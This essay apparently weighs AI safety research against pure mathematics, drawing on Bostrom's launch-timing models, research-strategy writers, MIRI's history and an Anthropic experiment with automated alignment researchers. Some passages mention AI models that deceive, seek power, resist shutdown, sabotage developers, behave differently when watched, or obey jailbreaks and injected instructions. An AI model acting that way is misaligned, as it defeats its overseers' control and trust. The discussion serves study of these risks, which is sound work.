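On some moral views, our obligations are mainly to people alive now. Bostrom considered such a view in 2003, when there were roughly six billion people. On that view, extinction would be bad because it would cut about 40 years from each of their lives. He thought this would be a large disaster, but in the same range as the continuing harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and what a person should do would depend on where she could help most.

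On these views, medical research is the strongest case for working on a specific problem, because people alive now will die if a treatment comes late. Suppose one unit in the worked example stands for 100,000 deaths prevented. The researcher's 7.8 units are 780,000 deaths prevented, and saving all eight billion people now alive would be 80,000 units. If safety work matters only because it might save those people, it does as much good as the research when it reduces the risk of extinction by 7.8/80,000, or about 0.01 percentage points.

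This is a high standard for one person to meet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 people work on AI safety and together reduce the risk by ten percentage points. Each contributes 0.002 points on average, a fifth of what the medical researcher would have to achieve. If she would bring the treatment forward by herself, she should stay in medicine.

Very few treatments depend so heavily on one person. If she is responsible for 1% of the acceleration, the break-even shift falls to 0.0001 points, and the average safety researcher achieves twenty times that. The next recruit probably achieves less than the average in either field. The medical case is therefore strongest for someone with an unusually large influence on a treatment, perhaps because few others study the disease.

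If advanced AI could greatly extend people's lives, it would raise the stakes on both sides. A patient who survives malaria in 2028 might live long enough to benefit from treatments for ageing, so saving her is worth more than we would otherwise think. But everyone who survives the transition would gain the same extra years, so the length of those lives more or less cancels out, and the comparison depends on the chance that the transition goes well. If that chance is 50%, the patient has only even odds of living those extra centuries, and the break-even shift for safety work falls from 0.01 points to about 0.005.

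The medical case also depends on when advanced AI arrives and how quickly it could help. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of general human ability would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people around the world. A treatment about to enter trials could save many lives in the meantime, but a laboratory starting from nothing today may be too late.

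Medical research on ageing could even make the transition safer by giving others more time to work on alignment. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without advanced AI. Humanity could then spend 50 years making AI safe, with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring at current rates.

### How long to wait for safer AI

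The rest of Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much the answer changes with the assumptions, even if we count only people alive now. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People live another 40 years on average without it and another 1,400 if it is successful, because their death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises average life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If successful AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold drops to 33%. Someone could accept these claims about average lifespan without thinking that anyone has a right to impose such a gamble.

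The next models let people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more future life than people lose by dying in the meantime. Bostrom gives these waiting times:

| What counts | Risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling by 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling by 1% a year |
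|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Future years are discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| The same, and extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the centuries of life that AI might add are mostly in the distant future, while the risk of dying at launch is near. A better life after launch shortens the wait. In the last column, where safety research progresses slowly, discounting raises the wait from zero to 29 years, and a better life after launch brings it back to zero.

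Changing whose lives count makes an even larger difference. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity's survival instead of ordinary deaths. Suppose those other threats carry a risk of 0.1% a year (an invented figure). If we replace the ordinary death rate in Bostrom's formula with that risk, and value survival above everything else, the wait for the 20% case rises from 8 months to about 29 years.

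Häggström, who had defended Bostrom's advice to mathematicians in 2014, wrote in *Full speed ahead* that he found the support for accelerating AI in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. One commenter on the paper objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a remote chance of immortality, and that people alive today do care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom replied that he wasn't claiming that only existing people matter, and that this view might be part of a more plausible one. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad.

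Old and sick people have more reason than young and healthy people to want AI soon, since they may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would further shorten the optimal delay before launch. Someone who wants to help these people could therefore reasonably support faster AI, more medical research, or both.

Safety research is still just as important. In the model behind the last row of the table, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the risk is still 20.6%. If safety research halves the risk every year instead, the best time is after 3.6 years, when the risk is 4.2%. At current rates, about 300 million people would die in the 4.8 years between those dates. So even someone who considers only people now alive, and is impatient for cures, has strong reasons to want faster safety research.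 But these figures describe the progress of the whole field, not one researcher's share of it, and assume that developers launch at the best time according to the model.

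## Can researchers make progress on a goal this broad?

High stakes don't help a researcher who has no idea what to do. The mathematician can start on her conjecture tomorrow by reading the partial results and trying to extend one, but nobody can start on "a good transition" that way. Several people who thought hard about how research succeeds would have called it a poor research goal. They were writing about science in general, but there is also evidence from AI safety itself, where one institute spent years trying to turn part of this goal into exact problems.

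### Problems with a line of attack

In *You and Your Research*, Richard Hamming (1986) recalls eating lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, where he worked as a mathematician. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and after that he had to find other people to eat with.

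Hamming considered a problem important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important", he said. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but Hamming didn't count them as important problems because nobody knew how to begin.

By this definition, the AI transition is an important problem only if somebody can attack some part of it, even though a good future would be enormously valuable. The same condition applies to famous conjectures. For most of the time since the Riemann hypothesis was posed in 1859, most mathematicians have had no reasonable attack on it, so Hamming would have told them to work on something else.

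The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles. By puzzles he meant problems that almost certainly have a solution and that their field already has rules for tackling. Science advances quickly partly because scientists choose such problems. The most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or achieving a lasting peace, are often not puzzles in this sense, because they may have no solution.

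A good transition, like a lasting peace, depends on what governments and companies do, and people disagree about what would count as success. But Kuhn put a cure for cancer in the same category, and hardly anyone thinks cancer researchers should give up. His observation explains why they study particular tumours, genes and drugs instead of trying to solve "cancer" all at once, and they use the larger aim to choose which ones.

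### Scientists who choose their own next step

In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962) asks how a group of people could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces and work separately, few of each person's pieces will fit together. If everyone gets a complete copy, the group will do little better than its best member. The fastest way is for them all to work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A manager who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could notice.

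Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought science works the same way, with each scientist choosing a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for her and adjusting to what others publish. In his view, nobody can plan the result because nobody knows in advance what it will be. Polanyi had misjudged relativity much as Hardy did. On a BBC radio programme in January 1945, months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he couldn't think of any technical use for the theory. Einstein had even less chance of foreseeing the bomb when he developed it, because a dozen or more major discoveries had yet to be made.

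Polanyi had also seen planners try to improve on this process. In 1945 a British funding committee asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, but this had almost no effect on the universities. A list of neglected subjects for the AI transition might be no more useful.

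Polanyi's strongest argument is against central direction, though, and people can share a broad goal without it. Safety researchers can each choose their own next problem and watch what the others find. Polanyi also claimed that guiding research towards any purpose other than its own deflects it from advancing science. But he allowed for emergencies, in which scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest, and he left research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. People who work on AI safety usually think the transition is an emergency, and many of them work for companies.

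The atomic bomb is also an awkward example for him. Scientists made the underlying discoveries without planning to build a weapon, but the United States then built one in a few years through a centrally directed project with a single aim. This suggests that directed research can work once the basic discoveries exist. It is much less clear whether alignment has reached that stage.

People working on Polanyi's jigsaw can only respond to pieces they can see, which is another difficulty for AI safety because AI companies keep much of their research private. They do this to protect commercial secrets, and sometimes because publishing the research could help others build dangerous systems. Number theorists can usually publish everything they find, so they benefit more from seeing each other's work.

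### A robot that ignored its target

Even a scientist who is free to choose her own problems may do badly by aiming directly at a distant goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, propose that most ambitious objectives give no guidance on how to reach them. They study programs that imitate evolution by producing many designs, keeping the most promising and varying those. If a program keeps only the designs that look closest to the goal, it may discard the ones that would eventually have led to it.

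They tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected the walls and the direction of the target. One version of the program kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the target. A second version took no account of the target when choosing networks. It rewarded robots for finishing somewhere far from where earlier robots had finished, and the experimenters stopped it when one happened to reach the target. For comparison, they also ran a version that chose networks at random. The successful runs were:

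| Maze | Search for the target | Search for novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, the search for novelty needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the search for the target. The hard maze had dead ends close to the target, and the only route to the target first led away from it. The program that rewarded closeness kept breeding robots that drove into the dead ends, and it did no better than chance.

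The last row is the most relevant to science. Once two outer walls were removed, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into empty space, and searching for novelty no longer had a significant advantage. Science also has few limits on where a search can go. A chemist could spend her life making new compounds that nobody needs, so scientists who look for novelty also need some sense of what is interesting.

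There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the maze results to research. Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to mislead a search that rewards getting closer to the target, so the results show that aiming at a goal can fail badly, but not how often this happens in research. The program's success also depended on what they counted as new. When it treated finishing points equally far from the target as the same, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. And a company can't try out powerful AI systems as freely as a simulated robot, which can fail tens of thousands of times without hurting anyone.

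If we apply the experiment to research, it counts against famous conjectures too. Someone who judges every idea by how close it seems to a proof can get stuck as the robots did. Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August was still useful because it led to a new result on a related problem. A safety researcher can likewise ask whether a project would make new kinds of work possible, even when she can't say how much closer it brings us to a good transition.

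### Turning alignment into mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to give mathematicians exact problems to work on. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and it was one of the first organisations to study how to make highly capable AI safe. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, remembers MIRI saying from about 2012 to 2014 that alignment was more of a mathematical problem than the programming problem it might look like.

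Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical agenda in 2014. One of its questions was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove or refute. Another was how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it is trying to predict. MIRI also wanted to design a system that would let people switch it off but wouldn't trick them into doing it.

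Another question was how an AI system could trust a more capable successor. Suppose a system will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe, and the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first system then has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the first system has to trust everything that follows from its own axioms. But Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The first system could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI's researchers found partial solutions, all with drawbacks.

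MIRI did prove some theorems. One showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate safely in a game where each would gain by cheating, because each can prove that the other will cooperate. The best-known result is "logical induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. They imagined a market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so its price works as a probability. Their algorithm sets the prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. As a result, the prices reflect patterns long before anyone has a proof. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, for example, the price of "the nth digit is 7" settles near ten cents for large n. The algorithm is much too slow to use, but it showed that a program can, in principle,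 reason this way.

MIRI's researchers made less progress on the off-switch problem. They listed the requirements for a solution, but none of the proposals they examined met all of them.

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research, and the following year it decided to keep most of it private. In 2020 it said this work had made too little progress. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before dangerous systems arrived. The participant in the LessWrong discussion says more bluntly that MIRI "mostly gave up" on finishing its agenda in time. Meanwhile, companies had made rapid progress with large neural networks, which are very unlike the idealized reasoners in MIRI's theorems. MIRI had set out to make a broad goal more precise, but its new goal of persuading governments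 to stop the development of superintelligence is also broad.

Some people think the remaining questions were never good research problems. One commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* considers many of them ill-defined or too hard. Several are about what someone can prove about programs in general, and most questions of this kind are hopeless because programs are so varied. Mathematicians make progress only in the parts of the subject that have enough structure.

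The commenter's example of an ill-defined question comes from decision theory. To choose well, an agent may have to consider what would happen if its own program gave a different answer than it does. But a program's output is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what the world would be like if 7 were not prime, and there is no such world to examine. Somebody first has to do the philosophy of deciding what a good answer would look like. The commenter thinks progress is possible if researchers can make the questions exact enough to answer while keeping them relevant to AI. A working mathematician in the discussion agreed with the criticism.

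Another participant was gloomier, and guessed that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to solving the problem. These are informal opinions, and others in the same discussion recommended newer mathematical agendas for AI safety. But the opinions do reflect a real difficulty, since the logical induction theorem meets Hilbert's standard for a solved problem yet has had no obvious effect on how companies build AI.

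MIRI's failure to finish could mean that alignment is too hard or that MIRI chose the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this kind of uncertainty with someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality, without knowing how hard the problem is. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how a failure is evidence about both the problem's difficulty and the approach's quality. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an approach is equally likely to be good or useless. In ten years, a good approach has an 80% chance of solving an easy problem and a 10% chance of solving a hard one.

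At the start, any approach has a 22.5% chance of success. If the first one fails for ten years, the chance that the problem is easy drops from 50% to about 39%. Ten more years of the same approach would then have only an 8% chance of success, compared with about 19% for a new approach. With these numbers, failure is a strong reason to change the approach but a weak reason to abandon the problem. MIRI's history is compatible with either conclusion, and one small institute's experience is weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable.

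### When an attempt does harm

Work on AI safety can leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. A mathematician who fails to prove her conjecture, by contrast, has lost some years and perhaps wasted a referee's time. As one commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* says, you can hardly make a mathematical problem worse, except by giving bad advice to the people working on it.

This can happen because a safer system is often a more useful product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They wanted systems to follow intentions that are hard to write down as rules. Companies later used this kind of training to turn language models into helpful chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose success brought much more money and competition into AI. Critics think this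 safety research shortened the time left for further safety research. Its defenders can reply that companies badly needed such a method and would soon have found one anyway. If so, the research may have done little harm, but the researchers can also claim less credit for making chatbots safer.

Launching advanced AI a few days sooner can cancel the benefit of one person's work. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so each day of waiting in the first year lowers it by about 0.0055 percentage points. A technique that lowers the risk by 0.01 points therefore helps as much as just under two days of waiting. If the technique also makes AI more profitable and brings the launch forward by three days, it increases the risk overall. This calculation leaves out the benefits of getting AI earlier.

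The mathematician who started the LessWrong discussion worries more about colleagues who join AI companies without thinking about safety, and writes that some of the best mathematicians are going to OpenAI without having considered existential risk for five minutes. The mathematician thinks it would be much easier to persuade many of them not to go than to turn them into alignment researchers. One commenter points out that the advice depends on what the danger is. Joining a company to help prevent the misuse of AI is more reasonable if misuse is the main danger than if the main danger is that companies will build something nobody can control.

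People who work on open problems can speed up AI too. A number theorist who helps a company improve its model's proofs may also help make the model better at everything else. Another commenter believes that mathematics has so far mostly made the situation worse, by helping companies build more capable systems with little thought for how to control them. The risk of backfiring therefore depends more on how closely someone works with the most powerful AI systems than on whether she chose safety or an open problem. MIRI's theorems were very unlikely to speed up AI, partly because nobody could run the algorithms. The work closest to real systems is the most likely to speed up AI, but it is often also the most likely to make AI safer.

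### Using a broad goal to choose narrow problems

Hamming saw a use for large questions. For years he spent about 10% of his time on them, refusing to discuss anything but "great thoughts" after lunch on Fridays. He asked questions such as how computers would change science, or what role they would have across the whole telephone company. Nobody could answer these questions, and Hamming didn't try, but he used them to choose what to work on during the rest of the week. In doing so, he noticed that he had believed his field was going in one direction while he was working in another.

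He also said that great scientists usually keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind while they look for a way to attack them. When a new idea gives them a way to attack one, they drop everything else. On this view, having no attack is a reason to keep watching a problem but not work on it yet. That fits the history of AI safety fairly well. In 2014 nobody could test whether a capable AI system behaves differently when it appears to be observed, because no such systems existed. Researchers can now run that experiment, and it is about as well defined as most experiments in psychology.

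Safety researchers can also use Hamming's advice to tackle an isolated problem only as an example of a whole class. He decided to work this way after becoming depressed at the thought of solving one computing problem after another for the rest of his life. Someone who finds a fault in one AI model has solved an isolated problem, since the company will probably replace the model within months, whereas a method that finds the same kind of fault in any model will still be useful next year. Thinking about the whole transition helps a researcher see why developing the method is the better project, even though she never works on "the transition" directly.

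A broad goal can guide choices only if it rules something out. If every project in a laboratory counts as helping with the transition, the complaint about the Biden administration's definition of AI safety applies to the goal too. A researcher can check whether her goal rules anything out by asking what result would make her stop. For example, someone who studies whether models hide their aims might decide in advance to drop her method if it can't detect aims she has deliberately trained a model to hide.

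Focused problems also need some outside justification, because an exact statement lets people know when they have solved a problem but doesn't give them a reason to work on it. Polanyi cited the discovery of Neptune as a feat of great daring and ingenuity that had no great importance for the rest of science. Fame can also lead researchers to choose problems badly. When Walter Brattain shared a Nobel Prize for work at Bell Labs, he promised not to let it affect him, but within weeks Hamming noticed that Brattain could work only on great problems. Hamming thought this was a common mistake, because great results usually grow from small problems that don't look impressive at first.

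### Problems of unknown difficulty

Hamming's test has a yes-or-no answer, but most researchers can see a possible attack without knowing whether it would take five years or five hundred. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) offers a way to estimate the chance of success in such cases. He assumes that a problem requires a fixed but unknown amount of effort, which could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. His examples include nuclear fusion and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

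The simplest version treats every doubling of effort as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Suppose people have already put in z years of work without success and the problem could take at most y years in total. The chance that one more year solves it is 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the probability that y years would be enough is only p, we multiply the result by p.

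Take a conjecture on which mathematicians have spent 1,000 years of work between them, and which they think would take 10,000 at most. Compare it with some invented safety problems that could take up to a million:

| Problem | Years of work so far | Most it could take | Chance from one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.043% |
| Safety problem | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.014% |
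| Safety problem that few people have studied | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.11% |
| Safety problem with only a 10% chance of any solution within the limit | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0014% |

The first safety problem could take a hundred times as much work as the conjecture, but another year's work on it is a third as likely to succeed. It is the better choice if solving it is worth more than three times as much as solving the conjecture. The logarithm keeps the difference in likelihood this small, because the problem might take a million years of work but might also take far less. Neglect has a larger effect. If only a tenth as much work has been done on a safety problem, another year's work on it is more likely to succeed than a year on the conjecture, because there may be an easy solution that no one has found yet.

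Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the size of the benefit and how much work others have already done. He applied a similar formula to fusion, assuming spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what has been spent so far. On these assumptions, each extra dollar yields about $22 in benefits. He offered this as a rough first estimate and wanted better figures before anyone relied on it.

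The model allows for hopeless problems. If a perpetual motion machine is impossible, p is close to zero, and trying to build one isn't worthwhile however neglected the problem is. Travel to other stars may be possible, but everyone can see that it won't happen soon, so the formula doesn't apply yet. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats teleportation as an exception too. A teleportation researcher might have no better option than to study some area of physics and hope for a new theory, which probably wouldn't lead to teleportation. So Hamming was right about teleportation, and his test and Cotton-Barratt's model disagree mainly about problems that might turn out to be easy.

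The model overrates broad goals in one respect, because it assumes that people would recognise a solution. They would recognise a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but they might not know whether a method for aligning superintelligence works until they had used it. A false solution could be worse than none if it persuaded a company to launch a superintelligence. Someone who uses uncertain estimates to compare many problems should also expect to have somewhat overestimated the most attractive one, since errors in its favour helped put it at the top.

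Researchers can treat the transition as many problems rather than a single one that is either solved or unsolved. Cotton-Barratt also considered fields like this. If the problems vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, each doubling of the field's total effort should bring roughly the same benefit. This model would suit much of AI safety, where better security or a better test is useful even if other problems remain open. But he excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the rest. People who think everything depends on aligning the first superintelligence believe they are in such a field, so the single-problem model suits their view better.

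Because the safety problem has a deadline, an extra year's work on it makes a difference only if everyone else's work falls just short by then. Suppose the field has put in 1,000 years of work so far and will have put in 10,000 by the time dangerous systems arrive. The chance that one more year is decisive is then about 0.0014%, a tenth of what it would be if only the work done so far counted.

If a solution would raise the chance of a good future by ten percentage points, ten years of one person's work would add about 0.0014 points. In the earlier break-even example, that is enough to beat work on the conjecture if a good future is worth a million units, but far too little if it is worth a thousand. The figure shrinks with every researcher who joins before the deadline and every AI system that takes over part of the research.

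## Which questions have to be answered before advanced AI arrives?

If AI will soon do research better than people can, the mathematician could leave alignment to it along with her conjecture. Bostrom advised thinkers to leave the eternal questions to more capable successors and work on getting competent successors. But getting competent successors also involves research questions, which AI might answer faster too. Some of these can probably wait. Others come up before any AI can help with them, or need an answer before anyone can rely on AI's help.

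### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of such work depends on when it is done. He imagines someone who considers AI the greatest threat to humanity's survival and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another danger was greater, that other researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have achieved more by starting later.

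The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. Because of it, an hour of research on a threat is worth more when the threat is close, other things being equal. MIRI's early work on idealized reasoners is quite a good example of nearsightedness.

For some kinds of work, though, earlier is better. Correcting a wrong direction helps more if it's done soon, and someone who learns a skill early has more years to use it. Recruiting is also better started early. Ord thought an hour of it could lead to a hundred hours of later work, at least until everyone who was easy to interest had joined. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

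Another reason to start early is that some research has to be done in sequence, with each step finished before the next begins. Ord was least certain about this reason, and the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growing the field or choosing its direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore wanted people to spend the next decade mainly on that work and to leave most research on particular risks until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or persuade other scientists to take it seriously.

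That decade is over. When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. By his reasoning, direct research is a better use of time now than it was then, because researchers can study systems much closer to the ones they worry about. If AI arrives soon, recruiting people has become less useful, since a recruit who needs five years of training may be ready too late.

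### Leaving questions to a larger workforce

The 2026 post *Which questions can't we punt?* ("punt" means "put off") is about research on AI strategy, meaning research on what people should do about the transition. It proposes that researchers concentrate on decisions people will face before the world's capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's level. Its guess is that this will take about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

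A workforce 100 times larger could do a year's worth of today's research in under four days, if the work can run in parallel. So if a question can wait until such a workforce exists, extra research on it now may be worth very little. According to the post, following its rule sometimes means postponing the more important question.

Under this rule, researchers would put off designing a legal system in which people could live alongside superintelligent agents, deciding how to divide the galaxies, and working out exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal instead of sabotaging its developers. They would also put off much of the work on aligning superintelligence, especially work on scenarios where a superintelligence suddenly appears in a world otherwise like ours. Someone who left number theory for the theory of perfectly rational agents may still be working on a problem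 that could wait.

The rule still leaves plenty of AI safety work to do. Researchers would still ask whether systems weaker than superintelligence might seek power, which early decisions will be hard to reverse, and which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work. They would also try to develop better concepts, because AI may become good at answering questions within an existing framework before it can invent a new one. The post recommends a quick first attempt even at questions judged able to wait, in case that judgement is wrong.

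The rule depends on AI improving fairly smoothly, so that people can use moderately advanced systems to prepare for much more advanced ones. If AI went from its present level to superintelligence in a few weeks, people would face the hardest questions before they had those systems to help. According to the post, someone who expects this could reasonably work on superintelligence now.

### Decisions that come before the help

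A common argument for working only on alignment is that nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this argument for some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for candidate drugs by hand helps mainly in the years before that happens, though those years can still matter a great deal to patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

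Other problems come early. A president or the head of an AI company could use only moderately capable AI to seize power. A later, more capable system couldn't easily undo the seizure, because the same person would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have some power than take over on its own.

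Some opportunities also disappear early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Negotiating a treaty or training an official takes years, and even superintelligent advice might not make either much faster.

Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with it, because whoever already has it has no reason to sign. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. They could therefore agree in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

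People can also prepare now to get better help from AI later. They can collect data and state questions precisely, so that AI can start on a problem sooner. They can change procurement and privacy rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment. They can influence what kind of advice AI gives, since a system that flatters a president would be a poor adviser however intelligent it was.

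These preparations matter more if events speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

On space, MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start preparing now, while *Which questions can’t we punt?* would leave most of the subject for later. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Nobody needs to know yet how to divide up the galaxies, but diplomats who sign a treaty in 2027 could accidentally settle part of that question. To let people defer the rest, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would need work today.

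Most of this work, such as getting a treaty signed, is for diplomats, lawyers and officials, and a number theorist might be no better at it than anyone else. Her skills are more likely to be useful in alignment, so she needs to know how much alignment work AI will take over.

### Does early human work add to AI's work or multiply it?

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post from 2025, describes two ways human and AI research might combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, no matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and check the work of AI systems, much as a professor supervises graduate students, so the better people understand the subject, the more use they can make of the AI.

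Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 1,000 years of research before AI takes over most of the work, and that AI then contributes the equivalent of another 99,000 years. Ten more years of early human work would have these effects:

| Model | Total with 1,000 human years | Total with 1,010 human years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: AI contributes 99,000 years whatever people know | 100,000 | 100,010 | 10 |
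| Multiplicative: each human year lets people use 99 years of AI work | 100,000 | 101,000 | 1,000 |

Early human work therefore keeps its value if people's understanding limits how much of the AI's work they can use. If AI soon needs no direction, the additive model is more accurate and the ten years make little difference.

Replies to the post disagree about how long people will hold AI back. One commenter expects human supervisors to do so only briefly, and would rather work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking systems too capable for people to check unaided, because better oversight would help with every research problem at once. Another doubts that anyone can yet measure how much safer such methods make a system, and thinks that finding out would take fundamental research. A third finds language models useful only on subjects the commenter already almost understands, since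 the models often give several convincing wrong answers before a right one.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa 2026) is closer to the multiplicative model. Africa thinks AI is rapidly taking over the technical work, but people still have to turn vague worries about AI into precise questions and judge whether the questions capture those worries. In March 2026 he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. If he is right, experienced researchers with good judgement are becoming more valuable. That is less encouraging for newcomers, who may need more than 18 months to develop such judgement.

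### An experiment with automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported how much of this work AI can already do. Chen and Kirchner are at Anthropic, and the team built its automated researchers from the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. The task was to retrain small language models so that they showed less of one particular fault. The ten faults were:

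- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source doesn't support
- concealing uncertainty
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get round a model's safety training
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a document
- power seeking
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

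For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. In each attempt, a researcher proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The researchers were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

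Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

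For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

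This doesn't show that AI is better at alignment research. The people submitted ideas they couldn't test and improve, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. Anthropic also reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't regard the contest as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people could build the tests, let AI find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

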